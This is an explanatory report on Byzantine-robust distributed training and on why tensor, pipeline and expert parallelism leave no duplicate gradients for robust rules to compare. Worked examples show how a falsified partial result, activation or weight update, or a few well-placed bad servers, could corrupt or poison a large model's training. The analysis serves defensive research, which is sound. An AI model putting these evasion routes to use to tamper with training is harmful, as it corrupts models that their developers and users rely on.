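# Why tensor and pipeline parallelism leave no redundant gradient to compare

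## What robust aggregation compares, and how large models are divided

Byzantine-robust training is the part of distributed machine learning that deals with workers (the machines or chips in a training run) returning wrong results. Leslie Lamport and colleagues introduced the word "Byzantine" to computer science in 1982 for components that fail in arbitrary ways. Researchers now use it both for chips with hardware faults and for participants who try to spoil a model or plant a hidden behaviour in it.

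Most defences assume that if many workers estimate the same quantity, a result far from all the others is probably wrong, and a rule such as the median can limit its influence. This approach suits training in which every worker holds the whole model. The largest models do not fit on one machine, so engineers split them across several, and there may then be no other output to compare a machine's output with. How well the defence still works depends on what the rules compare and how engineers divide the model.

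### One training step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are arranged in matrices and grouped into successive layers. Training repeats one step many thousands of times.

A training step begins with the forward pass. The network takes in a batch of examples, and each layer turns its input into an output, called an activation, which becomes the next layer's input. A loss function then reduces the final output to a single number that measures the error. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave the actual next word a low probability.

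The backward pass runs from the loss back to the first layer by the chain rule of calculus. Each layer receives the derivative of the loss with respect to its own output, the activation gradient. From that it computes the derivative with respect to its own parameters, the weight gradient, and the derivative with respect to its input, which goes to the layer before. Finally the optimiser moves the parameters a little way against the gradient. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the update is

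$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\, g_t,$$

where $x_t$ holds all the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ is the weight gradient and $\gamma$ is a small step size. Since the batch is a random sample of the training data, $g_t$ is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole data set. Two batches give two different estimates, scattered around the same true value, and robust aggregation depends on that scatter being small.

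### Ways of sharing the work

In data parallelism, each worker holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient on its own batch. The workers average their gradients and apply the same update, so the replicas stay identical. The academic literature on robustness mostly assumes a parameter server, a central machine that collects the gradients, combines them and sends out the new parameters.

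Large runs usually replace the server with an all-reduce, in which every worker contributes a vector and receives the sum of all of them. Dividing by the number of workers gives the average. Common implementations pass partial sums from machine to machine, so no single machine has to handle the whole group's traffic, and none ever holds all the individual vectors.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices within a layer across chips. Each chip multiplies the layer's input by its slice of a matrix. Depending on the direction of the cut, the chips then join their partial results end to end or add them with an all-reduce. They do this in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, so they need very fast links and normally sit close together.

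Pipeline parallelism splits a model between layers. Each worker holds a stage, a group of consecutive layers, and passes its activations to the worker with the next stage. Activation gradients travel the other way in the backward pass. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) writes the network as a chain of functions $f_p \circ f_{p-1} \circ \cdots \circ f_1$, one per stage. It contrasts data-parallel workers, which send weight gradients to be averaged, with pipeline workers, which send activations and activation gradients that the neighbouring stage uses directly in its computation.

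Engineers combine the schemes, so a replica can span many chips. The number of gradients available to compare depends on the number of replicas, which may be far smaller than the number of chips.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

A Byzantine worker is one that may send arbitrary values, through malice or fault. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) sets out the model that most later work follows. A server sends the current parameters $x_t$ to $n$ workers, of which at most $f$ are Byzantine. Each honest worker returns a vector $V_i$, an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. The Byzantine workers know everything in the system, including the honest vectors and the server's aggregation rule, and they can coordinate.

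In this model, a single Byzantine worker can make the average equal any vector $U$. If it is worker $n$, it sends $nU - (V_1 + \cdots + V_{n-1})$. Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for any weighted sum in which every worker has a nonzero weight.

The usual remedies replace the average with something nonlinear. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two rules that treat each parameter on its own. Write $V_{i,k}$ for entry $k$ of worker $i$'s vector. The coordinate-wise median takes

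$$g_k = \mathrm{median}(V_{1,k}, \ldots, V_{n,k})$$

for every $k$. The trimmed mean sorts the $n$ values, discards the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of them, and averages the rest:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n} \sum_{v \in U_k} v,$$

where $U_k$ is the set of values that remain and $\beta$ is below one half.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, works on whole vectors. An obvious candidate would be the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding workers can defeat it: one sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole set away, and the other sends that centre and wins. Krum avoids this by leaving remote vectors out of the count. Each worker's score is

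$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2,$$

where the sum runs only over the $n-f-2$ vectors nearest to $V_i$. The server uses the single vector with the lowest score and breaks ties by the lowest worker number. The proof requires $2f+2 < n$, which is the same as $n \geq 2f+3$. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which uses several low-scoring vectors instead of one. It had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one.

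An example with one parameter and five workers shows the difference. Suppose the honest gradients are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the mean and median are both 1.0. Now suppose worker 1 sends −9.2 instead of 0.8.

- The mean becomes (−9.2 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2) / 5 = −1.0. The update has the right size and the wrong direction.
- The median of the five values is still 1.0.
- The trimmed mean with one value cut from each end drops −9.2 and 1.2 and averages the other three, which gives 1.0.
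- Krum with $f = 1$ sums over the two nearest neighbours. The values 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05, and −9.2 scores about 206. The tie goes to the lower-numbered worker, whose value is 1.0.

If worker 1 had sent a very large positive number instead, the median would have moved to 1.1, an error no larger than the gap between two honest workers' values.

### Five conditions

These rules all test whether a gradient resembles the others, not whether it is correct. The resemblance is informative only under certain conditions, which the papers either state as assumptions or build into the setup.

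1. *Common parameters.* Every worker evaluates its gradient at the same point. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues the server broadcasts $x_t$ at the start of each round, and for that reason all honest vectors estimate one and the same gradient.
2. *Matching coordinates.* Entry $k$ refers to the same parameter in every vector. A median of seventh entries means nothing if the seventh entry belongs to layer 2 for one worker and to layer 40 for another. Krum has the same need, because a distance between vectors subtracts entry from entry.
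3. *Clustering.* Honest gradients lie close together because the workers' data are alike. Yin and colleagues assume that all data points come from one distribution.
4. *Honest majority.* Fewer than half of the compared vectors are false. Krum needs slightly more than a bare majority, as its condition $n \geq 2f+3$ implies.
5. *Separate vectors.* The aggregator, itself trustworthy, sees each worker's vector individually. A sum from an ordinary all-reduce is useless for this purpose, since the false vector is already inside it.

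Recent theory puts clustering and the honest majority into one inequality. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, use a definition from earlier work under which an aggregation rule $A$ is robust if, for every possible set $H$ of $h = n - f$ honest workers,

$$\lVert A(V_1, \ldots, V_n) - \bar{V}_H \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \frac{\kappa}{h} \sum_{i \in H} \lVert V_i - \bar{V}_H \rVert^2 .$$

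Here $\bar{V}_H$ is the average of the honest vectors. The left side is the squared error of the rule, and the right side is the spread of the honest vectors times a constant $\kappa$. If the honest vectors are identical, the rule returns that shared vector, and the guarantee weakens as they spread apart. The constant cannot be smaller than $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.125 with 10 Byzantine workers among 100, is 2 with 40, and grows without limit as $f$ approaches half of $n$.

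Krum's guarantee similarly depends on the spread of the honest vectors. The true gradient must be longer than their standard deviation times a factor that increases with $n$ and $f$. For five workers, one of them Byzantine, the formula in Blanchard et al. gives a factor of about 4.2. Larger batches make the requirement easier to meet by reducing the noise in each vector.

Clustering can fail with no attacker present. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple case in which an odd number of honest workers each report +1 or −1 with equal chance. The true mean is 0, but Krum and the coordinate-wise median always return +1 or −1, however many workers there are. The paper's more realistic case is a set of handwritten digits in which half the images belong to one class, a quarter to a second class, and so on. Gradients from images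 of the same class resemble one another, so the median-like rules select gradients from the two most common classes and discard the rarer ones as unusual. The model learns only those two of the ten classes. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that imbalanced data and language tasks often produce gradient noise with heavy tails, where the median and the mean differ permanently.

### Errors smaller than the honest spread

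In the five-worker example, the false value lay far outside the honest range, but false values inside that range can also do harm. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) found in *A Little Is Enough* that small, consistent deviations could defeat the robust rules of the time, which were designed to stop large ones.

Karimireddy and colleagues explain why in general terms. Honest gradients differ because of sampling noise, and a rule that uses only one round's gradients cannot distinguish a small bias from that noise. A deliberate bias does little damage in one round, but it adds up over many rounds because it keeps pointing the same way, while honest noise largely cancels. They prove a lower bound for every rule without memory of earlier rounds, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For some problems, such a rule leaves an error of at least the order of $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ however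 long training runs, where $\delta$ is the Byzantine fraction of workers, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves.

Their remedy is to give the comparison a memory. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, its momentum,

$$m_i^{t} = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^{t},$$

and the server applies the robust rule to these averages. (This $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average forgets; it is unrelated to the trimming fraction.) Averaging over time shrinks the spread among honest workers, and a steady bias that the noise used to cover now stands out. The method presupposes that the same workers are Byzantine from one round to the next. If a different set can be Byzantine in every round, the lower bound applies to all algorithms, with memory or without.

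Ruan and colleagues have since worked out how much momentum buys. Without it, a robust rule reaches an error floor of order

$$\frac{\kappa\,(\sigma^2 + G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

in which $\sigma^2$ measures sampling noise, and $G$ and $B$ measure how far the workers' average gradients differ because their data differ. Momentum removes the contribution of $\sigma^2$. The contribution of $G^2$ stays, and matching lower bounds show that no sharper analysis of these methods will remove it. An attacker can therefore still hide in real differences between the workers' data, which makes the clustering condition a permanent limit on this family of defences.

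Work on data-parallel training also covers Muon, an optimiser now used for language models, which replaces the momentum of each weight matrix with an approximately orthogonal matrix before the update. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) aggregates the workers' momentum robustly, then applies Muon's step, and proves convergence down to an error floor determined by the differences between workers' data. The proof assumes that fewer than half the workers are Byzantine and that the honest workers' gradients differ by a bounded amount. In simulated runs under attack, the paper's Muon configuration predicted text better than the SGD versions tested. The language model in those runs had 38 million parameters and would fit on any single accelerator, so the experiments do not test a divided model.

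### Giving several workers the same data

A stricter approach removes the variation among honest workers' gradients. If several workers hold the same parameters and receive the same batch, their correct gradients are equal, so a deviation of any size is visible. The requirement that honest gradients cluster becomes a requirement that they be equal. The other four conditions remain, but each group that shares a batch now needs its own honest majority.

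*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea with tools from coding theory. In the simpler of its two schemes, the server puts workers into groups of $r$, gives every member of a group the same data, and takes a majority vote on the vectors they return. With $r = 2f+1$, even a group that contains all $f$ Byzantine workers has an honest majority, so the server recovers the exact sum of gradients and the finished model is identical to one trained with no adversary. This requires no statistical assumptions about the data.

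Chen and colleagues prove that exact recovery against $f$ Byzantine workers requires computing every gradient at least $2f+1$ times, whatever the encoding. Protecting against one bad worker therefore takes at least three times the gradient computation, and protecting against six takes at least thirteen times.

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) gives up guaranteed exact recovery to use less computation. It assigns workers to small groups at random and takes a majority vote in each, which removes most false vectors. The server then averages the votes in larger batches and applies a robust rule, such as the median, to those averages. The expected number of false votes falls exponentially with group size, so the group size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of Byzantine workers to keep the number of false votes roughly constant. With 300 workers, six of them Byzantine,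 in random groups of three, a group can return a false vote only if it contains at least two of the six, and the expected number of such groups is about 0.1. This triples the computation, whereas guaranteeing exact recovery would multiply it by thirteen.

That saving depends on corrupt machines falling into groups at random. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, point out that an adversary who can choose which machines to corrupt will target a majority in selected groups, and that the DETOX theory applies only when fewer than one in forty machines are Byzantine. Their scheme, Aspis, uses overlapping groups. With seven workers and three copies of each task, every possible trio shares one task, so there are 35 tasks and each pair of workers can check each other on five of them. An honest worker can disagree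 only with Byzantine ones, so the server can flag any machine that disagrees with more workers than there are Byzantine machines. Colluding workers can avoid being flagged by limiting how many workers they disagree with. Having so many tasks also requires large batches, which can make the trained model worse.

Konstantinidis and colleagues say that all work of this kind, including their own, assumes a reliable server that owns the whole data set and can give any part of it to any worker. Voting also requires that the workers in a group can compute the same gradient. In these schemes they can, because each worker holds the entire model.

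## One layer on two chips and one pipeline of two stages

Tensor and pipeline parallelism are designed so that chips don't hold copies of each other's parameters, which leaves no shared gradient to vote on. Examples with a single number in place of each matrix are enough to show how this affects robust aggregation. The examples use the layouts of real training systems, but the numbers are illustrative and all arithmetic is the author's own.

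### A matrix split between two chips

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, alternates attention blocks, which combine information from different words, with feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately. A feed-forward block multiplies its input $X$ by a matrix $A$, applies a simple nonlinear function $f$ to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $B$:

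$$Z = f(XA)\,B.$$

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, cut $A$ into groups of columns and $B$ into matching groups of rows. With two chips the block becomes

$$Z = f(XA_1)B_1 + f(XA_2)B_2.$$

Chip 1 computes the first term and chip 2 the second, both from the same $X$, and an all-reduce adds the two. If $A$ were cut by rows instead of columns, each chip would have only a partial sum for each entry of $XA$. Since $f$ of a sum is generally not the sum of the $f$s, the chips would have to communicate before applying $f$. With the column cut, they need only one all-reduce per block in the forward pass.

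Megatron-LM uses a smooth function called GeLU for $f$. This example uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, because it makes the arithmetic easier. The values are $X = 1$, $A_1 = 3$, $A_2 = 1$, $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = -1$.

- Chip 1 computes $f(1 \times 3) \times 1 = 3$.
- Chip 2 computes $f(1 \times 1) \times (-1) = -1$.
- The all-reduce returns $Z = 3 - 1 = 2$ to both.

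Now let chip 2 report 7 instead of −1. Both chips receive $Z = 10$.

A robust rule would have to compare 3 with 7, but these are terms of a sum. If 3 and −1 were gradients from two data-parallel workers, they would be noisy estimates of one quantity, and the gap between them would reflect the noise. Here 3 and −1 are the honest values, and both are exactly right despite the gap. The median of 3 and −1 is 1, and the median of 3 and 7 is 5. Neither median estimates the correct answer, 2, which is the sum of 3 and −1.

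A sum is $n$ times a mean, but replacing that mean with a median or a trimmed mean can give the wrong sum even when every chip is honest. Suppose four honest chips have partial results of 3, −1, 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 2. Their median is 0, and multiplying it by four still gives 0. The trimmed mean drops 3 and −1, the two contributions largest in magnitude, and also gives 0.

Shoeybi and colleagues divide the table of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input, among chips by vocabulary. For any given word, one chip contributes the vector and the others contribute zeros, so a median over eight chips would return zeros for every word.

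Chip 1 has no other good way to check chip 2's contribution. With only two chips, it can subtract its own 3 from 10 to get chip 2's 7. A positive contribution from chip 2 is impossible here, because ReLU never returns a negative value and $B_2$ is −1, but chip 1 cannot detect this because only chip 2 holds $B_2$. In a group of eight, subtraction would give chip 1 only the combined contribution of the other seven.

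### A correct calculation on a false input

Let the loss be $L = (Z-2)^2/2$. With honest chips $Z$ is 2, the loss is zero, and so is every gradient. After chip 2's false report, $\partial L/\partial Z = 10 - 2 = 8$, and chip 1 applies the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\, f(XA_1) = 8 \times 3 = 24.$$

The true value is 0. Chip 1 did its arithmetic correctly, but on a wrong input. Its gradient for $A_1$ is also 8 instead of 0.

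The error then passes to the earlier layers, because each computes its weight gradients from the derivative passed back to it. The preceding layer needs the derivative of the loss with respect to $X$, and each chip computes a share of it, 24 on chip 1 and −8 on chip 2. A second all-reduce adds the shares and returns 16 to both chips, although the true value is again 0.

Suppose both chips now take one step of SGD with a step size of 0.01, and chip 2 behaves honestly from then on. $A_1$ and $B_1$ become 2.92 and 0.76, $A_2$ and $B_2$ become 1.08 and −1.08, and the output is about 1.05. The model had no error before the step, and its loss is now about 0.45. $B_1$, which is on the honest chip, changed more than any other parameter.

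In data parallelism, a Byzantine worker adds one false vector to a collection of otherwise correct ones, and robust rules depend on the correct ones. In a tensor-parallel group, a single false term in an all-reduce can make every chip's gradient wrong. The attention block is divided among chips in the same way as the feed-forward block. Each chip handles some of the attention heads, which work in parallel, and an all-reduce adds up their contributions. In the design of Shoeybi and colleagues, a transformer layer therefore needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so there are many places to insert a false term.

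A false share in a backward all-reduce does less damage than a false term in a forward one. If chip 2 computes its forward term correctly and falsifies only its share of the derivative with respect to $X$, the error corrupts the weight gradients of earlier layers but not those of this block.

### Two stages in a row

A tensor-parallel group usually sits inside one server (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, 2022), so a Byzantine chip in it is more likely to be faulty than controlled by an attacker. Pipeline stages can be much further apart. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes pipeline parallelism as the main technique for decentralised training, in which many separate contributors supply the machines.

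Write $h_s$ for the activation that stage $s$ sends forward, $\theta_s$ for its parameters and $g_s$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $h_s$. The chain rule gives the stage's weight gradient and the activation gradient it sends back:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_s} = g_s\,\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial \theta_s}, \qquad g_{s-1} = g_s\,\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}.$$

Both depend on $h_{s-1}$, which a stage receives only from the previous stage, and on $g_s$, which it receives only from the next stage.

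Suppose a pipeline has two stages, where the first computes $h = w_1 x$ and the second computes $z = w_2 h$. Let $x = 1$, $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 3$ and the loss be $(z-5)^2/2$. Stage 1 sends $h = 2$ to stage 2, which computes $z = 6$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ is $6 - 5 = 1$. Stage 2's weight gradient is $1 \times h = 2$, and it sends back an activation gradient of $1 \times w_2 = 3$. Stage 1 multiplies that activation gradient by $x$ to get its own weight gradient, 3.

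The two weight gradients, 2 and 3, belong to different parameters, so their median is as meaningless as that of the partial results 3 and −1. Lu and colleagues describe this as a lack of comparable values. They add that a stage that receives a vector of zeros from its predecessor cannot determine whether the zeros are genuine.

### Three things a stage can falsify

Stage 1 can corrupt the activation it sends forward. If it sends 1 instead of 2, stage 2 computes $z = 3$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z$ becomes −2, and the weight gradient of stage 2 becomes $-2 \times 1 = -2$ instead of 2. Stage 2 is honest, but it now raises a parameter that it should lower. A check on the gradient's size alone would miss the error, because only the sign is wrong. Stage 2 also sends back an activation gradient of −6 instead of 3. In a longer pipeline, that error would also reach any stages before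 the malicious one.

Suppose instead that stage 1 is honest and stage 2 sends back an activation gradient of −3 in place of 3. Stage 1 then computes a weight gradient of −3 and moves its parameter the wrong way. The later stages are unaffected in that step because they have already received correct activations and activation gradients.

*Its own weight update.* A stage can carry out both passes correctly and then set its parameters to any values. With a step size of 0.1, stage 1 should move $w_1$ from 2 to 1.7. If it sets $w_1$ to 1 instead, while stage 2 correctly updates its weight from 3 to 2.8, then in the next step stage 1 sends $h = 1$ and stage 2 computes a weight gradient of −2.2. That gradient would have been about −0.41 if stage 1 had updated correctly. In a sense −2.2 is correct, because it is the exact derivative of the loss for the current model. Repeating stage 1's calculation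 with its current parameters gives the same activation, so finding the fault requires knowing what those parameters should have been.

| What stage $s$ falsifies | Other workers' gradients that go wrong in the same step |
|---|---|
| Activation | Those of all later stages, and those of all earlier stages through the backward pass |
| Activation gradient | Those of all earlier stages |
| Weight update | None; in later steps every stage trains around the altered parameters |

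Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the same difference in how far false activations and false activation gradients spread. In a pipeline of eight stages where the fifth is malicious, a false activation affects all seven honest stages, and a false activation gradient affects four. Like Lu and colleagues, they assume that the first and last stages are honest, because those stages handle the data and the loss, so the attackers in both studies always have honest workers on both sides.

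The spread of errors also makes it harder to identify the worker responsible. Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the nonlinear functions in later layers can amplify a small corruption until it becomes noticeable several stages downstream, where an honest worker appears to be at fault. In the two-stage example, someone who saw only the weight gradients would find the wrong sign at stage 2, although the false activation that caused it came from stage 1.

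How soon a false update takes effect depends on the schedule. *Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism*, by Snewin and Ajanthan, compares two kinds. GPipe, a synchronous schedule, sends a batch through the pipeline in small pieces, and all stages update their parameters together at the end of the batch, so a false update first matters in the next batch. In an asynchronous pipeline, each stage updates after every backward pass, so a false update can affect the next piece. Honest gradients in such a pipeline are also out of date by different amounts. With four stages and an update for every piece, stage 1's gradients are three updates old and stage 4's are current.

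### Crashes and stored copies

The same lack of redundancy limits recovery from crashes. In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) deliberately stopped workers in seven training layouts on eight GPUs. Losing any stage halts a pipeline, and losing one chip breaks the matrix operation that a tensor-parallel group shares. In data-parallel training, the remaining workers can divide up the lost worker's data and continue. Aljbab and Barrak classify that remedy as degenerate for tensor and pipeline parallelism, because the workers have no separate shares of the data to redistribute.

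Storing a copy of each worker's parameters and optimiser state on disk or on another machine lets a replacement resume after a crash. The copy offers little protection against false values, because nobody uses it to compute a second activation or gradient for comparison. A crash is also noticeable because it stops the run, whereas the run continues with the false 7. Aljbab and Barrak exclude Byzantine behaviour and silent data corruption from their tests, and the mechanisms they examine rely on the surviving workers being sound.

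### Copies inside a tensor-parallel group

A tensor-parallel group does keep some duplicates. Every chip holds the block's input $X$ and the sum $Z$ that the all-reduce returns. Every chip also holds the parameters of layer normalisation, which rescales activations between blocks, and performs all of it. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, and between blocks every chip drops the same entries because all the chips start from the same random seed. Shoeybi and colleagues duplicated this work because it is faster than having one chip do it and broadcast the result.

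Korthikanti and colleagues worked out how much memory the duplicates take. The activations that one chip must store for one layer occupy

$$sbh\left(10 + \frac{24}{t} + \frac{5as}{ht}\right)$$

bytes, where $s$ is the length of the text, $b$ the number of texts processed together, $h$ the width of the layer, $a$ the number of attention heads and $t$ the number of chips. The 10 stands for what every chip holds in full. In a group of eight, leaving aside the last term, each chip stores $10 + 3 = 13$ units, of which 10 are copies. The operations behind them need little computation, however. The copies fill much of the memory and cover very little of the work.

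Comparing them would reveal faults that arise after the all-reduce. If both chips receive $Z = 2$ and chip 1 then makes an error in the normalisation, its result will differ from chip 2's. With three or more chips, a majority would also show which one is wrong. The comparison would also reveal a missing all-reduce. In the two-chip example, chip 1 would continue with 3 and chip 2 with −1, when both should have 2. *TTrace* (2025) reproduces 11 silent bugs from the public issue pages of Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library, and at least two of them came from omitted all-reduces that left a partial sum in place of the total.

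A false partial result is different because it enters before the copying. According to NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, the documentation for the library that carries out these exchanges, every participant in a sum all-reduce receives an identical result. If chip 2 contributes a false 7, both chips hold 10, so comparing their results reveals no error. Comparing their normalisation parameters doesn't reveal it either, because both chips receive the same false activation gradient, compute the same false weight gradient and make the same update. Their copies stay equal while drifting away from the correct values.

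*Plumbline* (2026), a study of faults in language-model training code, describes a bug that gave every chip the same wrong gradient. When eight chips shared each layer of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, certain normalisation weights received eight times their proper gradient because the code applied an all-reduce to a gradient that the chips had already summed. The second all-reduce added eight equal copies of the total and gave every chip the same result, so comparing the chips would not have exposed the error. The loss curve might not have exposed it either, because faults of this kind affect only some of the parameters and the loss can still fall.

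Comparing copies of $Z$ is also weak against a malicious chip, because the chip can keep a correct copy, present it whenever asked, and still contribute a false term to the next all-reduce.

Later engineering removed part of this redundancy to save memory. In the sequence parallelism of Korthikanti and colleagues, each chip performs normalisation and dropout only for its own portion of the text. Two operations replace the all-reduce. The first gives each chip a portion of the sum, and the second later assembles the portions on every chip. The traffic is the same, and the undivided 10 in the formula becomes $10/t$. But only one chip now normalises each portion, and the assembly step copies any mistake it makes to all the others, so comparing copies can no longer catch the mistake.

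### Whole sub-networks on separate workers

Expert parallelism divides a layer in another way. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many separate feed-forward networks, the experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them for each word. Engineers place whole experts on different workers. The activation for a word travels to the workers that hold the chosen experts, and the layer adds up their outputs using weights from the router:

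$$y = p_1 E_1(x) + p_2 E_2(x).$$

The two experts have different parameters, and training makes them into different functions, so there is no reason to expect their outputs to match, even when both are computed honestly. This is true even though both experts received the same input and each output is the complete result of a network, not a partial matrix product.

Suppose the router gives two experts weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their outputs are 2 and 4. Then $y = 1.4 + 1.2 = 2.6$. If the second expert's worker returns 20 instead of 4, $y$ becomes 7.4. With a loss of $(y - 2.6)^2/2$, the derivative with respect to $y$ is 4.8, so the honest first expert receives an activation gradient of $0.7 \times 4.8 = 3.36$ instead of 0. The router's gradient is also wrong, because it depends on the experts' outputs.

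At first, a false output from an expert does less damage than one from a tensor-parallel chip, because it affects only the words that the router sent to that expert, not every word. Attention blocks in later layers then combine the affected words with others. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained two small mixture-of-experts models under attack, but their defence checks what passes between pipeline stages. The attacks they describe do not include false messages between experts inside a stage.

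### The five conditions

The five conditions for a useful comparison can now be checked against all three layouts. The entries refer to workers within one replica.

| Condition | Tensor parallelism | Pipeline parallelism | Expert parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common parameters | Fails: each chip has its own slices | Fails: each stage has its own layers | Fails: each worker has its own experts |
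| Matching coordinates | Fails for weight gradients; partial results match only in shape | Fails for weight gradients; activations may match in shape | Fails for weight gradients; outputs match only in shape |
| Clustering | Fails: the terms have no common value | Fails: the layers compute different things | Fails: the experts are different functions |
| Honest majority | Fails: each term has one source | Fails: each activation has one source | Fails: each output has one source |
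| Separate vectors | Fails: the all-reduce returns only a sum | Partly holds: the next stage sees the message, but may itself be Byzantine | Partly holds: the receiving worker sees each output, but may itself be Byzantine |

Partial results from two chips have the same dimensions, and their corresponding entries are meant to be added. A program that took their median instead would run without an error but return a meaningless answer.

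An honest majority is not enough here, however few workers are Byzantine. Even if only one worker in a thousand is Byzantine, that worker is the only source of its own partial result. Checking the result requires a second source, which can come from repeating the calculation or from giving extra workers combinations of the slices.

Replicas can supply a second estimate of a weight gradient because, as Shoeybi and colleagues explain, chips in the same position in different replicas hold the same parameters. When Dolatabadi and colleagues say that the pipeline setting makes robust aggregation impossible, they mean aggregation along the pipeline. They treat averaging weight gradients between replicas as a separate problem for the existing rules. Activations are harder to compare, even between replicas, because each replica processes different data. Lu and colleagues note that activations vary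 more with the data than gradients do, and conclude that averaging-based robust rules would not preserve accuracy. They also say that most people who start a decentralised run have the resources for only one pipeline.

Even with several replicas, one false activation can corrupt the weight gradients of every shard in its replica. The comparison for each shard then includes a false vector, even when every worker holding that shard is honest.

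## Counting the copies in two documented training runs

How far a false activation can distort a run depends on how many replicas the run keeps and how many servers each replica occupies. Both numbers follow from the training layout, which some developers publish. If engineers use $t$-way tensor parallelism and $p$-way pipeline parallelism on $N$ chips, each replica takes $tp$ chips, so the run has $N/(tp)$ replicas and that many copies of every shard. The layouts below come from technical reports and papers, while the copy counts, server counts and percentages are this report's own calculations.

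### Llama 3 on 16,384 chips

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs in servers of eight. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the layout for texts of 8,192 tokens (words or fragments of words) combined 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism. Each replica therefore took 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, or 16 servers, and the full cluster held 128 replicas. A smaller configuration on 8,192 GPUs held 64 replicas of the same size.

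For every shard, 128 workers held the same parameters in the same order, and each computed a gradient from different text. These workers meet the conditions of common parameters and matching coordinates, while workers inside a single replica do not. Each replica processed 16 texts per step, or about 131,000 tokens. If the texts are assigned to replicas at random, the gradients from honest workers should cluster, with some sampling noise.

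With this many copies, a robust rule could tolerate one bad server. The server can corrupt the gradients of its own replica, which puts one false vector among the 128 for each shard, and a median or trimmed mean would limit that vector's influence. The smallest possible robustness constant, $f/(n-2f)$, is 1/126, or about 0.008. Identifying the outlying replica would also narrow the search for the bad server to 16 machines.

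Accidental faults will usually affect fewer than 64 replicas in the same step. Meta attributed six of the run's interruptions, 1.4% of the total, to silent data corruption. That count excludes faults that nobody noticed, but even many times as many faults would be unlikely to strike 64 replicas at once.

### When half the replicas are spoiled

Several bad servers do more damage than their number suggests. Call a replica spoiled if it contains at least one bad server, since that server can send a false activation or partial result that corrupts the gradients of every shard in the replica. If each server is bad with probability $a$, independently of the others, a replica of $m$ servers escapes only when all $m$ are good. The expected share of spoiled replicas is

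$$1 - (1-a)^m .$$

For Llama 3's 16-server replicas, 1% of bad servers would spoil about 15% of the replicas. The share reaches one half when

$$a = 1 - 0.5^{1/16} \approx 0.042,$$

which is about 87 of the 2,048 servers. Around that point an honest majority becomes a coin toss, and the median loses its guarantee.

Errors spread along the pipeline, so the 87 bad servers corrupt about 64 of each shard's 128 copies. If errors stayed in the shard where they began, each shard would have only five or six bad copies, which a robust rule could easily outvote. Because of this spread, a defence that can in principle tolerate almost half of the vectors being false can tolerate only about 4% of the servers being bad.

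An adversary who can choose which servers to corrupt needs fewer, because random placement puts some bad servers in replicas that already have one. Corrupting one server in each of 64 replicas is enough, or 3.1% of the total. Random placement requires about 0.69 bad servers per replica (the natural logarithm of 2), as long as each replica has more than a few servers. The number of bad servers needed therefore depends almost entirely on the number of replicas rather than their size.

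The formula describes the worst damage these servers could do. A server that falsifies only its own weight gradients corrupts the comparison for one shard but not the rest of its replica, and a false activation gradient reaches only the earlier stages. A small hardware error may also fade before it matters. The count best fits deliberate attacks and large errors in the forward pass.

### Eight replicas for long texts

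Meta also trained Llama 3 on texts of 131,072 tokens in one phase. For this phase it added context parallelism, which divides each text among several workers. The layout on 16,384 GPUs became 8-way tensor, 16-way context, 16-way pipeline and 8-way data parallelism.

Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* that the workers that share a text also hold the same parameters and contribute to the same gradient sum. Each shard therefore still had 16 × 8 = 128 holders, as many as before, but they no longer worked separately. Attention relates each token to earlier ones using vectors called keys and values. In every layer, the 16 workers on a text collect one another's keys and values before they compute attention, so one worker's false keys can change the others' results.

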